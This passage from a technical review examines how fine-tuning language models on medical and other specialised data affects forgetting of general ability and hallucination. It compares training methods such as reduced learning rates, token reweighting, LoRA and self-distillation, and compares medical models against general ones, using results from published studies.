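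The table gives average scores in percent for the three models at a learning rate of 1 millionth and at one five times larger.

| Method | Medical, small rate | General, small rate | Medical, larger rate | General, larger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
| Averaging old and new weights | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |

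With ordinary SFT, scores at the larger learning rate were 2.4 points higher in medical calculation and 31 points lower in general ability than at the small rate. For Gemma 3, the larger rate gave a slightly lower medical score and a general score of 26.6% instead of 67.3%. These figures compare only the two rates, so they show how much the rate matters, but they don't show that the small rate prevents all loss of general ability. Lin and colleagues found that some loss remained in certain cases.

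Their mathematical analysis points the same way. For a fixed gain G in the new field and an effective step size λ, they derive, under certain assumptions, an upper limit on the damage to general text:

damage ≤ k₁ · G + k₂ · G² · λ

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term and leave the first untouched. The formula sets a ceiling and does not predict the actual loss, but it fits the finding that a small rate helps a great deal without always being enough.

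The learning rate can also be too small. When Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 395,000 mathematics examples, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best, and the model learned less mathematics at a tenth of that rate. The hospital can't rely on a rate copied from a paper and would have to try several.

### Reweighting difficult tokens

The constants in that formula depend mainly on hard tokens, meaning those to which the model gives a low probability before training. Lin and colleagues found that most tokens in the MedCalc solutions were easy for the models. The hard ones tended to involve specialist content, such as the number in "conversion factor, 3 mme/mg". Ordinary SFT makes its largest updates on these tokens, and the team's method, token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), reduces their influence. For a target token with probability p, the weight is

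w = max( p^(1/τ), 0.01 )

and the loss is the average of w · (−log p) over all the target tokens. Training recalculates the weights at every step but treats them as constants when it adjusts the model. As *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the settings, 0.01 is a floor that keeps any token from vanishing, and τ is the median of the average losses of the examples in the batch.

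If τ is 0.5, the weight is p². An easy token with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, and a hard token with probability 0.1 has a loss of 2.303, so the hard token counts 22 times as much in ordinary SFT. Reweighting reduces the easy token's loss to 0.085 and the hard token's to 0.023, so the hard token counts about a quarter as much as the easy one. The hard token's weight increases as the model learns to give it a higher probability.

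This is slightly worrying for the hospital, because TALR gives less weight to tokens like the "15" in "15 mg per kilogram". Lin and colleagues show that hard tokens become rare by the second pass through the data, and they take this as evidence that the model does learn them. But performance is sensitive to τ. Qwen3-4B scored 21.7% on MedCalc with τ fixed at 1, compared with 58.3% when τ was adjustable.

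At the larger learning rate, TALR raised the general score from 38.1% to 50.2% but lowered medical accuracy by 1.6 points. Ordinary SFT at the small learning rate scored far higher than TALR on general ability and less than a point lower on medical accuracy. Lowering the learning rate therefore preserved more general ability than changing the loss function did.

A separate test in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) supports the result on retention but shows a clearer trade-off with performance in Galician, a language of north-western Spain. After ordinary SFT on Galician, Qwen3-4B lost an average of 14.3 points across four general tests. It lost 0.7 points with a small learning rate and 0.9 with TALR. But when Galician answers were compared directly with the original model's, ordinary SFT scored 89.0%, counting ties as half, while the small learning rate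 and TALR both scored 77.5%.

### Choosing settings with retention in view

Joshi and colleagues tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per training step) for SFT on Qwen2.5-7B. They selected the combination with the highest sum of new-task gain and Δ, so a one-point loss in general ability cancelled a one-point gain on the new task. When the new task was chemistry questions, the chosen model gained 34.6 points on them and lost 1.4 points of general ability. Selecting on chemistry alone would have increased the gain by 2.2 points and the loss by 7.1.

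Most of the losses in their experiments were on tests that require the model to write code, mathematics, or text that follows instructions. Multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable, and Lin and colleagues saw the same contrast. A hospital that checked its model only with a test such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, could therefore miss damage to the model's ability to give one-line replies in milligrams. The gap also suggests that much of the measured loss is difficulty producing usable answers rather than lost knowledge.

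Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign, such as how far the weights had moved, that could replace the general tests, but none identified the runs with severe forgetting. Developers may still be able to run fewer tests. For SFT on all three of the study's tasks, three benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests led to the same choice of settings as all nine categories.

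### Other ways to keep general ability

Studies of the remedies below mostly measure how often a model answers correctly and follows instructions, and they seldom measure hallucination. Joshi and colleagues include TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but with fixed answer options, so it does not count false claims in free text. MedCalc marks only the final result, which may be wrong because the model invented a fact or made an arithmetic error. A method that preserves a model's general scores could leave its hallucination rate in medicine unchanged, or even raise it, and none of these studies would show it.

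#### Mixing in general data

The simplest remedy is to mix general and medical data, as the Baichuan-M2 team did. If arithmetic appears in the same batches as dose questions, a weight change that harms multiplication immediately raises the training loss.

Harmon and colleagues' comparisons offer some indirect support for mixing training data. OpenThinker3, trained on reasoning problems from several fields, forgot 8.4% of questions, while a model of the same size that NVIDIA trained on code reasoning forgot 17.7%. The two models differ in other ways too, and Harmon and colleagues attribute part of the code models' losses to answers in the wrong format. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *RAFT* that the results of mixing are sensitive to the proportions. Mixing also doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its general ability, since MedGemma's MMLU Pro score fell even though one stage of its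 training used a mostly general mixture.

#### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the kind of change that training can make. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction as the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + B · A

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so together they hold about 524,000 numbers, or 3% as many. The hope is that a correction with so few adjustable numbers cannot change much else.

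Lin and colleagues' results are a weak test of whether LoRA preserves general ability, because their LoRA models hardly learned the medical task. In the Galician experiment, LoRA did learn the task, scoring 90.5%, but it lost 13.4 points of general ability, almost as much as ordinary SFT. Its instruction-following score fell by 45.6 points, compared with 25.1 for ordinary SFT. Training only a small number of weights evidently does not protect general ability when the updates are large enough.

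#### Distillation on the model's own outputs

The example answers in SFT may differ in style from anything the model would write itself. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which Joshi and colleagues compare with SFT, trains on the model's own attempts. The model in training, the student, first writes an answer to the question. A slowly updated copy of the same model, the teacher, then reads the question, the correct answer and the student's text, and calculates probabilities for each next token. Training reduces the distance between the two:

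loss = Σ KL( teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities )

where the sum runs over the tokens of the student's answer. If the student has written "The dose per kilogram is", the teacher, with the correct answer in view, might give "15" a probability of 0.9 where the student gives it 0.3. Training raises the student's figure and has less reason to change the wording around it.

Joshi and colleagues dispute the claim, made by advocates of this approach, that learning from its own outputs is what prevents a model from forgetting. Carefully tuned SFT was about as good as SDFT on chemistry and on using software tools. SDFT was clearly better only on the third task, US bar exam questions, where it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. With losses limited to 3 points, SDFT still gained 18.5 on the bar exam and SFT only 7.3.

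RAFT combines the two kinds of training. The original model first rewrites each reference answer in its own style, and software discards rewrites whose meaning has changed too much. Another model then merges the remaining rewrites with the reference answers. In the second stage, the student learns from the merged answers and from the original model's probabilities on the student's own attempts. Across three small models and five fields, including law and government, Li and colleagues report relative improvements over ordinary SFT of 23.2% in the field, 18.2% on a general question-answering test and 10.2% on instruction-following. They describe this as recovering part of the loss.

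#### Repair after training

A hospital whose specialised model has already lost general ability can use SFT-as-context, a method from Tang, Hua and colleagues that leaves that model unchanged and runs the original model after it. The specialised model answers first, then the original model receives the question and that answer and writes the final reply. Across their tests, this kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning, and general scores came within 2.2 points of the original models' on average. In the nutrition task, the original model rejected non-food inputs 98.0% of the time, even with the specialised model's answer in its prompt. The method requires running two models for every question.

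Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, attach a small extra network to the damaged model instead. It adds a correction to the model's last internal state, just before the model calculates token probabilities:

h_repaired = h + λ(x) · c

Here h is the damaged model's state, c is the correction, and λ(x) is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt x. The network learns to open the gate for general questions and close it for questions in the model's own field. A second network, trained on nine damaged models, generates the repair for a new one. Its input is the difference between the new model's internal activity and the base model's on 150 general prompts, and it needs no data from the new field.

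The team tested this on LoRA versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B specialised in three further tasks, including classifying contract clauses. Before repair, these models already retained about 82% of the base models' average general score. Repair raised that to 93.4%, and the models kept 99.5% of their average score in their own fields.

Some of the improvement after repair is new learning rather than recovery, because the repair network was trained largely on the training sets of the same general benchmarks. For instance, after specialisation in reading comprehension, the repaired Qwen model scored 70.4% on a science test, compared with 51.4% for the base model.

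Training on contract clauses cut Qwen's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 39.3% to 3.6%, and repair brought it back to 39.4%. The added network is about 0.13% of the model's size, so it seems unlikely to have supplied all that mathematical ability by itself, and most of the ability had probably survived in the weights. Llama's knowledge score on MMLU barely recovered. The same specialisation reduced it from 64.0% to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and repair raised it only to 28.4%.

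## Whether specialised models hallucinate less than general ones

It seems natural that a model trained on pharmacology would make fewer false statements about drugs. If the hospital's general model invents doses because it has seen too little text about them, more drug text ought to help. There is also an argument for the opposite view, which goes roughly like this:

1. On medical questions, medical models hallucinate more than general ones.
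2. Medical training is what makes them worse.
3. A hospital that wants fewer invented doses should therefore leave the general model as it is.

The first premise has decent evidence behind it, at least for older models. The second has much less, and the conclusion depends on it.

### General models against medical ones

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) compared seven general models with four medical ones on seven tasks. The median share of responses without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 18.7 to 31.3 percentage points).

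The tasks come from the Med-HALT benchmark. Three of them test reasoning. In the first, the prompt presents a randomly chosen answer to a medical question as correct, and the model has to judge whether it is. In the second, the model should recognise that none of the listed options is right. The third consists of nonsensical questions that the model should not treat as real. The other four tasks test memory of the medical literature. The model receives an article's abstract, title, link or number in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and must supply the matching title or link. Few doctors could do this from memory either, and a model that fails may still know medical facts such as the dose of paracetamol.

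Kim and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. This significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. The score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from Google, rose from 87.6% to over 97%. The prompt adds no medical facts, so at least some of the errors must have come from how the models used information they already had.

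In an audit that supports this, physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to mistakes about cause or the order of events, and the rest to other failures such as missing knowledge. If they are right, giving a model more drug references addresses only the smaller share of these hallucinations.

The audit can't show that medical training had weakened the medical models' reasoning, though, because all five models it covered were general ones. Seven annotators with clinical training read the models' answers about 20 published hospital cases, and they disagreed a lot. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement about the type of hallucination was 0.27, which Kim and colleagues call moderate. One annotator marked a summary down for leaving out a gastric bypass, which is an omission rather than a false statement.

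### What an unmatched comparison leaves open

The two groups of models differed in much more than medical training. The medical group included PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca and AlpaCare, all built on early versions of Meta's Llama. The general models came from companies such as OpenAI and Google and were mostly newer and probably far larger. MedGemma is more recent and still scored only 28.6% to 61.9%, but showing that medical training was responsible would require results from its base model, Gemma 3, on the same tasks.

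*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports the share of answers labelled as hallucinations for three medical models and one general model on three sets of medical questions.

| Model | Starting point, with release date | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA-7B (medical) | Llama 7B, February 2023 | 57.3% |
| Meditron-7B (medical) | Llama 2 7B, July 2023 | 55.7% |
| BioMistral-7B (medical) | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | 44.6% |
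| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (general) | Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | 20.8% |

The general model hallucinates least, by a wide margin. But the rate also falls with each newer base model, including among the three medical models. The age of the base models could explain the pattern on its own, but so could medical training combined with chance in the order of the first three rows, and four models are too few to tell which.

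A medical model can outperform its base model and still do worse than a recent general model. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that the medical models MedGemma 4B and BioMed-R1-8B improved on their base models by about 17% and 20% in relative terms, but Qwen3-8B, which had no medical tuning, had the best average score in the comparison. That score is more useful to a hospital choosing a model to download, while the gains over the base models are more useful to one deciding whether to train its own.

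### Medical models against their own base models

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared each of seven medical language models with the model it was adapted from, so size and architecture were identical within each pair. The models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the method is still worth copying.

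The most unusual feature of Jeong and colleagues' study is that they chose a prompt separately for each model. Language models are sensitive to details such as whether the answer options are labelled with letters or numbers, and wording that suits one model rarely suits another. Giving both models the prompt designed by the medical model's developers would therefore put the base model at a disadvantage. For each model, the researchers combined 11 prompt formats with 10 sets of worked examples, tried all 110 combinations on up to 500 practice questions and used the best one for the real test. Where a medical model came with a recommended format, they kept it and varied only the examples.

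They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times and recorded the difference in accuracy each time. A medical model counted as better or worse only if the middle 95% of these differences lay entirely on one side of zero. A tie therefore means the test did not detect a difference between the two models. On a set of 500 questions, a real difference of two points could easily count as a tie.

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, added more models and questions about clinical notes. The results below are shares of all combinations of model pair and question set, with three worked examples in each prompt.

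| Type of question | Medical model better | Tie | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge (2024) | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes (2025) | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

On knowledge questions, medical training made models worse about three times as often as it made them better. On questions about clinical notes, it did so about twice as often. One plausible reason for the losses on notes is that much of the training text came from research articles, which are written very differently from discharge summaries. When both models in each pair of medical and general models received further training on the test's own type of question, the medical models scored an average of 1.6% higher on knowledge questions but no higher on notes.

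This supports the second premise, with the major caveat that Jeong and colleagues measured accuracy on questions with fixed answers, not hallucination in free text.

#### A large gap with a doubtful cause

*Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models* (Dorfner, Dada et al., 2024) reports the most striking figure against medical models. The study used 347 case questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 140 from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), chosen because the medical models had probably not trained on them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

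| Medical model | General model | NEJM, medical | NEJM, general | JAMA, medical | JAMA, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 30.0 | 64.3 | 17.9 | 57.1 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 74.1 | 74.6 | 66.4 | 65.0 |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 37.2 | 46.4 | 27.9 | 52.1 |

The smaller OpenBioLLM is 34 points behind its general counterpart on the NEJM cases, while the larger one is level with its own. Dorfner and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have caused forgetting. That may be part of the reason, but two of these three pairs don't really match. According to the list of base models in Jeong and colleagues, OpenBioLLM-70B started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but OpenBioLLM-8B started from plain Llama-3-8B, which lacks the instruction training that Meta gave the "Instruct" version. The 34-point gap therefore includes the effect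 of that training, and the one properly matched pair shows no difference.

BioMistral shows even more clearly why the choice of comparison model matters. Its developers built it from version 0.1 of Mistral's instruction-tuned model. Dorfner and colleagues compared it with version 0.2, and it lost badly. When Jeong and colleagues compared it with version 0.1, it was the only one of the seven medical models they tested that consistently beat its base model.

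Some of the lowest scores probably don't measure medical knowledge. OpenBioLLM-8B got 17.9% on the JAMA cases, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. PMC-LLaMA got 2.3% on the NEJM cases, and Dorfner and colleagues had to rearrange the prompt before it produced comprehensible output. A hospital couldn't use such a model, but its failure to follow instructions isn't evidence that it learned false medical information.

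### Noticing that information is missing

Questions about hospital records, unlike exam questions, often can't be answered from the information available. A model that invents a weight or test result to fill the gap is hallucinating. Dorfner and colleagues tested this with LongHealth, a benchmark built on 20 fictional patient records. The first task is to answer questions about long documents, the second adds unrelated documents, and the third tests whether the model recognises that the records don't contain the information.

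OpenBioLLM-70B scored 80.2% on the first task, against 81.7% for its base model, and 75.6% against 77.9% on the second. On the third it scored 62.9% against 91.7%. These two models are the properly matched pair, which had level scores on the journal cases. Medical training had apparently removed much of the model's ability to notice a gap in the record, but a developer who looked only at the journal cases would conclude that it had made no difference.

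JSL-MedMNX-7B, a medical model based on Mistral 7B, showed the opposite pattern, doing worse than Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on the first two tasks and better on the third. It may have become better at spotting missing information, or simply more likely to reply that something was missing, which would raise its score on the third task and lower it on the others. To distinguish these explanations, an evaluator would have to count how often it said information was missing when the answer was in the record.

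A similar pattern appears in *MedLoCoMo* (2026), a newer benchmark of questions about patients with several hospital admissions. MedGemma 27B had the best overall score among the specialised models, mainly because it correctly abstained on unanswerable questions. It was weak on answerable questions that required evidence from more than one admission. Lingshu-32B had the highest judged score among the specialised models on questions spanning several admissions, but it failed to abstain on the unanswerable ones.

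In *MedVH*, medical image-and-text models fine-tuned on small datasets also hallucinated more than general models, despite doing better on standard medical tasks.

### Detecting hallucinations and producing them

The hospital might also want its model to check doses that somebody else has written, which is a different skill from writing them. A model could recognise "50 mg per kilogram" as wrong when asked about it and still write an equally wrong dose when asked for one.

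Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested only hallucination detection in *MedHallu*. They took 10,000 questions and correct answers based on medical research articles, had a general model write a false answer to each question, and asked other models to judge which answers were hallucinated. The tested models did not write the answers, so the results are not evidence that medical models hallucinate more, although people sometimes cite them as such.

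Even on detection, the two groups differ little when the prompt leaves out the passage needed to answer the question. The paper reports an average F1 score of 0.533 for general models, excluding GPT-4o, and 0.522 for medical ones, though the general models' individual scores average about 0.55. When the prompt included the passage, the gap was clear, with the general models averaging 0.784 and the medical ones 0.660. OpenBioLLM-8B's score fell from 0.484 to 0.424 when the passage was added.

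These averages mix models of different ages and families, so the objection to Kim and colleagues' medians applies here too. The closest to a matched pair are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical. Without the passage, the medical model detected hallucinations better, scoring 0.619 against the general model's 0.522. Judging from the reported figures, it caught about 59% of the hallucinations, compared with about 39% for the general model, but raised more false alarms. With the passage, the general model scored slightly higher, at 0.797 against 0.773.

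Pandit and colleagues also let the models answer "not sure", and they report that medical models rarely did. This was true of OpenBioLLM-8B, which gave a definite answer to 99.7% of questions, compared with 33.9% for GPT-4o. The pattern reverses in the near-matched pair, where UltraMedical, the medical model, gave a definite answer to 69.7% of questions and the general Llama to 98.2%.

Training a model to detect hallucinations seems to work. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a detector for medical images and text based on Qwen3.5-9B. Each test item paired a supported answer with a hallucinated one from the same medical context. The detector classified both correctly in 70.1% of pairs, compared with 54.4% for the base model. Such a detector would be useful to a hospital that wanted to check another model's answers, but these results are not evidence that the detector's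 own answers would contain fewer hallucinations.

### Newer models

Recent comparisons with base models look more favourable to specialisation. *Medmarks* (2026) tested six medical models on many medical benchmarks and compared several of them with their base models by mean win rate, or how often a model beats the other models tested.

| Base model | Win rate | Medical model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
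| Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | MedGemma 4B | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.376 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | MedGemma 27B | 0.502 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 | AntAngelMed | 0.552 |

The gains are modest but hold across most of the datasets. None of these medical models existed when Jeong and colleagues did their first study.

The advantage of specialised models appears to shrink as the base model gets larger. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) found that MedGemma 4B beat Gemma 3 4B in most specialties, with the largest gain in kidney medicine, and was completely wrong less often in all of them. At 27 billion weights, MedGemma was better in some specialties but had no advantage in kidney medicine, neurology or radiology. *MedProb* (2026) found a similar pattern using probing, which trains a simple classifier to read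 the answer to a medical question from a model's internal activity at each layer. Probing worked clearly better on the medical model than on the general one at the smaller size, especially in the later layers, but the results were close at the larger size. A likely explanation is that large general models have already learned much of what they could learn from medical text.

The advantage also depends on whether the model has to work from memory. In *MedMeta* (2026), models wrote the conclusions of medical meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Automated judges rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly higher than Gemma's when both models worked from memory. When the prompt included the relevant material, neither the judges nor human experts found a significant difference. A hospital with a good drug reference and working search software therefore has considerably less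 reason to choose a medically trained model.

So the 2024 finding no longer holds as a general rule about accuracy. Developers can now make medical models that beat the base models they were built from on medical tests, though this seems to be easier with small models. It is much less clear whether those models also make fewer false statements, because most of these tests score chosen answers, diagnoses or overall quality. Baichuan-M3, which has a low rate of false claims by its developers' own measure, is a counterexample to any rule that medical models must hallucinate more. But the fine-tuned model in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) recalled nothing about newly introduced entities with uncommon names, so training on new facts does not guarantee that a model can recall them. All the matched comparisons here concern medicine, so it would be risky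 to assume that legal models behave the same way.

As described earlier, both sizes of MedGemma also scored roughly a tenth lower than their base models on MMLU Pro. The larger model therefore lost about the same share of its general ability as the smaller one, but its medical gains were less consistent.

By contrast, *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports a higher English MMLU-Pro score for MedGemma 27B (74.3%) than for Gemma 3 27B (68.5%). These scores correspond to 139 and 128 correct answers out of 187, but the full test has thousands of questions, so the study evidently used a small subset, presumably the medical part. The higher score is therefore further evidence of medical gains and doesn't show whether the model kept its other abilities.

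## How learning new facts causes forgetting and hallucination

Suppose the hospital's base model reliably gives the right dose of paracetamol, but gives the wrong one after the hospital trains it on the doses of some newly approved drugs. The wrong answer is both a hallucination and a case of forgetting. A developer who counts hallucinations and forgetting separately will count this error twice, and a method that prevents it will improve both figures.

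The hospital could avoid the risk by supplying new doses through retrieval instead of training the model on them. If it does train the model on them, it has to find out how much old knowledge the training damages. Most of the direct evidence comes from general models, rather than medical ones, trained on short facts from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata.

### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

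To measure what a model forgets, researchers must first find out what it knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this for a version of PaLM 2, a general model from Google, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They put each question to the model in 10 different prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples. For each prompt they collected one greedy answer, generated by always taking the most probable token, and 16 sampled answers, generated by picking tokens partly at random. They then sorted the facts into four categories.

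| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
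| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The Unknown label seems to be reliable. After training on other facts, the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

### Slow learning and late damage

Gekhman and colleagues then trained the model on sets of equal size that contained different shares of Unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside those sets. The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the Unknown ones, and fell as it learned the rest. When half the set was Unknown, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes.

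A straight line describes the relationship well:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

Here K and U are the Known and Unknown facts the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the set is Unknown, U rises from 0 to 0.5 as the model learns all of that half. Predicted accuracy then falls by about 4.2 points, matching the actual fall.

The four-point difference understates the damage, because over a third of the test questions were about facts the model never knew and so could not forget. The damage is clearer in the facts it knew best. A model trained only on Unknown facts answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly at its best point in training and 55.8% at the end.

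Early stopping, which means ending training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks, avoids most of this harm. At that point, removing the Unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference. But early stopping works because the model hasn't yet learned most of the new facts, so it is of little help to a hospital that wants to teach its model new doses. It is better suited to teaching the model a format, such as answering in one line.

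Another option is to filter out the Unknown facts and train for as long as necessary. Of the remaining data, MaybeKnown facts work best. Training on them gave 43.6% accuracy overall, compared with 40.5% for facts the model knew perfectly (HighlyKnown), mainly because the model became better at recalling other facts that it half knew. Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping the Unknown questions but changing their answers to "I don't know". With this change, longer training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer.

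Filtering does not prevent all forgetting, however. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, trained two models only on MaybeKnown facts and then sorted all the facts again. Of the 34,426 facts that were HighlyKnown to Qwen2-7B before training, 21% dropped at least one category. The figure for Llama 3 8B was 14%. Some facts change category by chance when the prompts change, but a retest of the untrained model suggested that training caused a good part of the changes.

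### Measuring the loss of old facts directly

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, isolated the effect by using only the two extreme categories. They trained the model on 8,000 HighlyKnown facts, which teach the question format without adding knowledge, and 8,000 Unknown facts, which are new to the model. They also held out a further set of HighlyKnown facts, on which any lasting fall in accuracy is a loss of old knowledge. They count this loss as hallucination, which they define as a wrong answer to a question the model got right before fine-tuning.

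Most of the experiments used Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. Accuracy on the held-out facts rose to 93% during the first one or two passes, as the model got used to the format. It then fell by about 15 points while the model learned the new facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on familiar facts, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the new facts caused the drop.

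Two models with 7 and 8 billion weights showed the same pattern, with losses of 11 to 12 points. Both lost more of their MaybeKnown facts, with Llama 3.1 8B falling from about 63% to 45% on these. This should concern hospitals, because many drug doses are probably MaybeKnown facts for a general model.

### Freezing part of the model

Most of a language model's weights are in its attention and feed-forward layers. Attention layers bring in information from the earlier tokens that are relevant at each point. Feed-forward layers then process the result, and earlier research suggests that they store much of the model's factual knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues froze one kind of layer and trained the other. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

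| Weights trained | New facts | Known facts in training | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

Training only the attention layers preserved the old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. Like early stopping, this method can teach a format while keeping new facts out.

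Freezing gives no protection beyond that. When Kaplan and colleagues trained one part of the feed-forward layers, the model learned 24.2% of the new facts and its held-out accuracy was 88.3%, between the two extremes. Forgetting roughly followed how much the model learned, whichever weights were trained. The paper is inconsistent about how much of the attention block developers can safely train. Its appendix on the larger models says that training the whole block does not prevent forgetting and that developers must train only a single component of it, but the results it cites show the whole block doing as well as any component. A developer should test this before relying on it.

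### Self-distillation

Self-distillation lets the model learn the new facts and keep most of the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the format, and froze a copy as the teacher. They then continued training on the full set with a second term in the loss:

loss = next-token loss + λ · τ² · KL( softmax(z_teacher / τ) ‖ softmax(z_student / τ) )

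Here z is the set of raw scores a model gives to all possible next tokens, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The KL term is an average over the tokens in the training examples. The weight λ was 1 and the temperature τ was 0.5. This temperature doubles every score before the comparison, which concentrates the penalty on the most likely tokens. Unlike the teacher in the SDFT method described earlier, this teacher never receives the correct answer as a hint.

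The two terms conflict on a new fact because the teacher doesn't predict the answer. The next-token loss is strong enough for the model to learn the fact anyway, while the penalty discourages other changes in the probabilities. The model learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary SFT. Its held-out accuracy fell about 2 points from its peak, to 90.8%, compared with a fall of about 15 points, to 78.0%, under ordinary SFT.

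Among the teachers tested, a copy of the model frozen before any training gave the worst retention of old facts and slowed the learning of new ones, probably because it hadn't learned the answer format. A larger λ protected old facts better but delayed the learning of new ones.

Methods that restrict the weights did much less to preserve held-out accuracy than methods that restrict the outputs. Kaplan and colleagues tried LoRA, weight decay and two penalties for moving away from the earlier weights. Even with the best settings for each, held-out accuracy ended between 80.4% and 83.4%.

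#### A test on ordinary instructions

Real training data rarely consist of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers. They measured old knowledge with 229 questions that the base model could answer reliably. They measured answer quality with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares a model's answers with reference answers.

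| Training | Held-out facts at the end (%) | Preferred answers on AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 82.0 | 38.8 |
| Ordinary SFT | 79.5 | 50.5 |
| Self-distillation | 85.2 | 52.3 |
| Attention layers only | 86.0 | 47.2 |

Ordinary SFT first raised factual accuracy to 86.9% and then lowered it by 7.4 points. On the 229 questions, that is about 17 fewer correct answers than at the peak, but only about 6 fewer than at the start. The direction agrees with the main experiment, but the effect is small and rests on few questions. The base model's AlpacaEval score varied by 2 points between runs, so self-distillation's lead over ordinary SFT on that test is weak evidence of a real difference.

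### Three explanations for the loss

One explanation is that training teaches the model to give plausible answers even about facts it hasn't learned, because every training example rewards answering, including those about unfamiliar facts. If so, unfamiliar facts should do similar damage whatever their subject.

Another explanation is limited capacity. A model can store only so much, so new facts push out old ones. If this is right, the losses should grow with the number of new facts and affect all kinds of old ones.

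Kaplan and colleagues favour interference as the explanation, meaning that a new fact disturbs old facts that the model represents in a similar way. Learning about an invented town would then damage the model's knowledge of real towns, while learning about something unlike a town would do little harm.

To compare the three, they taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had name-like labels made from pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the facts in both cases. With name-like labels, its score on held-out places fell by 39 points at a million facts, while with identifiers it fell by between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million.

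This is strong evidence against limited capacity as the main cause, since storing a million identifiers also uses capacity. Labels made by replacing one or two tokens of an invented name with random pieces gave intermediate results. The similarity column below compares the base model's representations of the labels and of real city names before fine-tuning, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

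| Labels of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Points lost after 10,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

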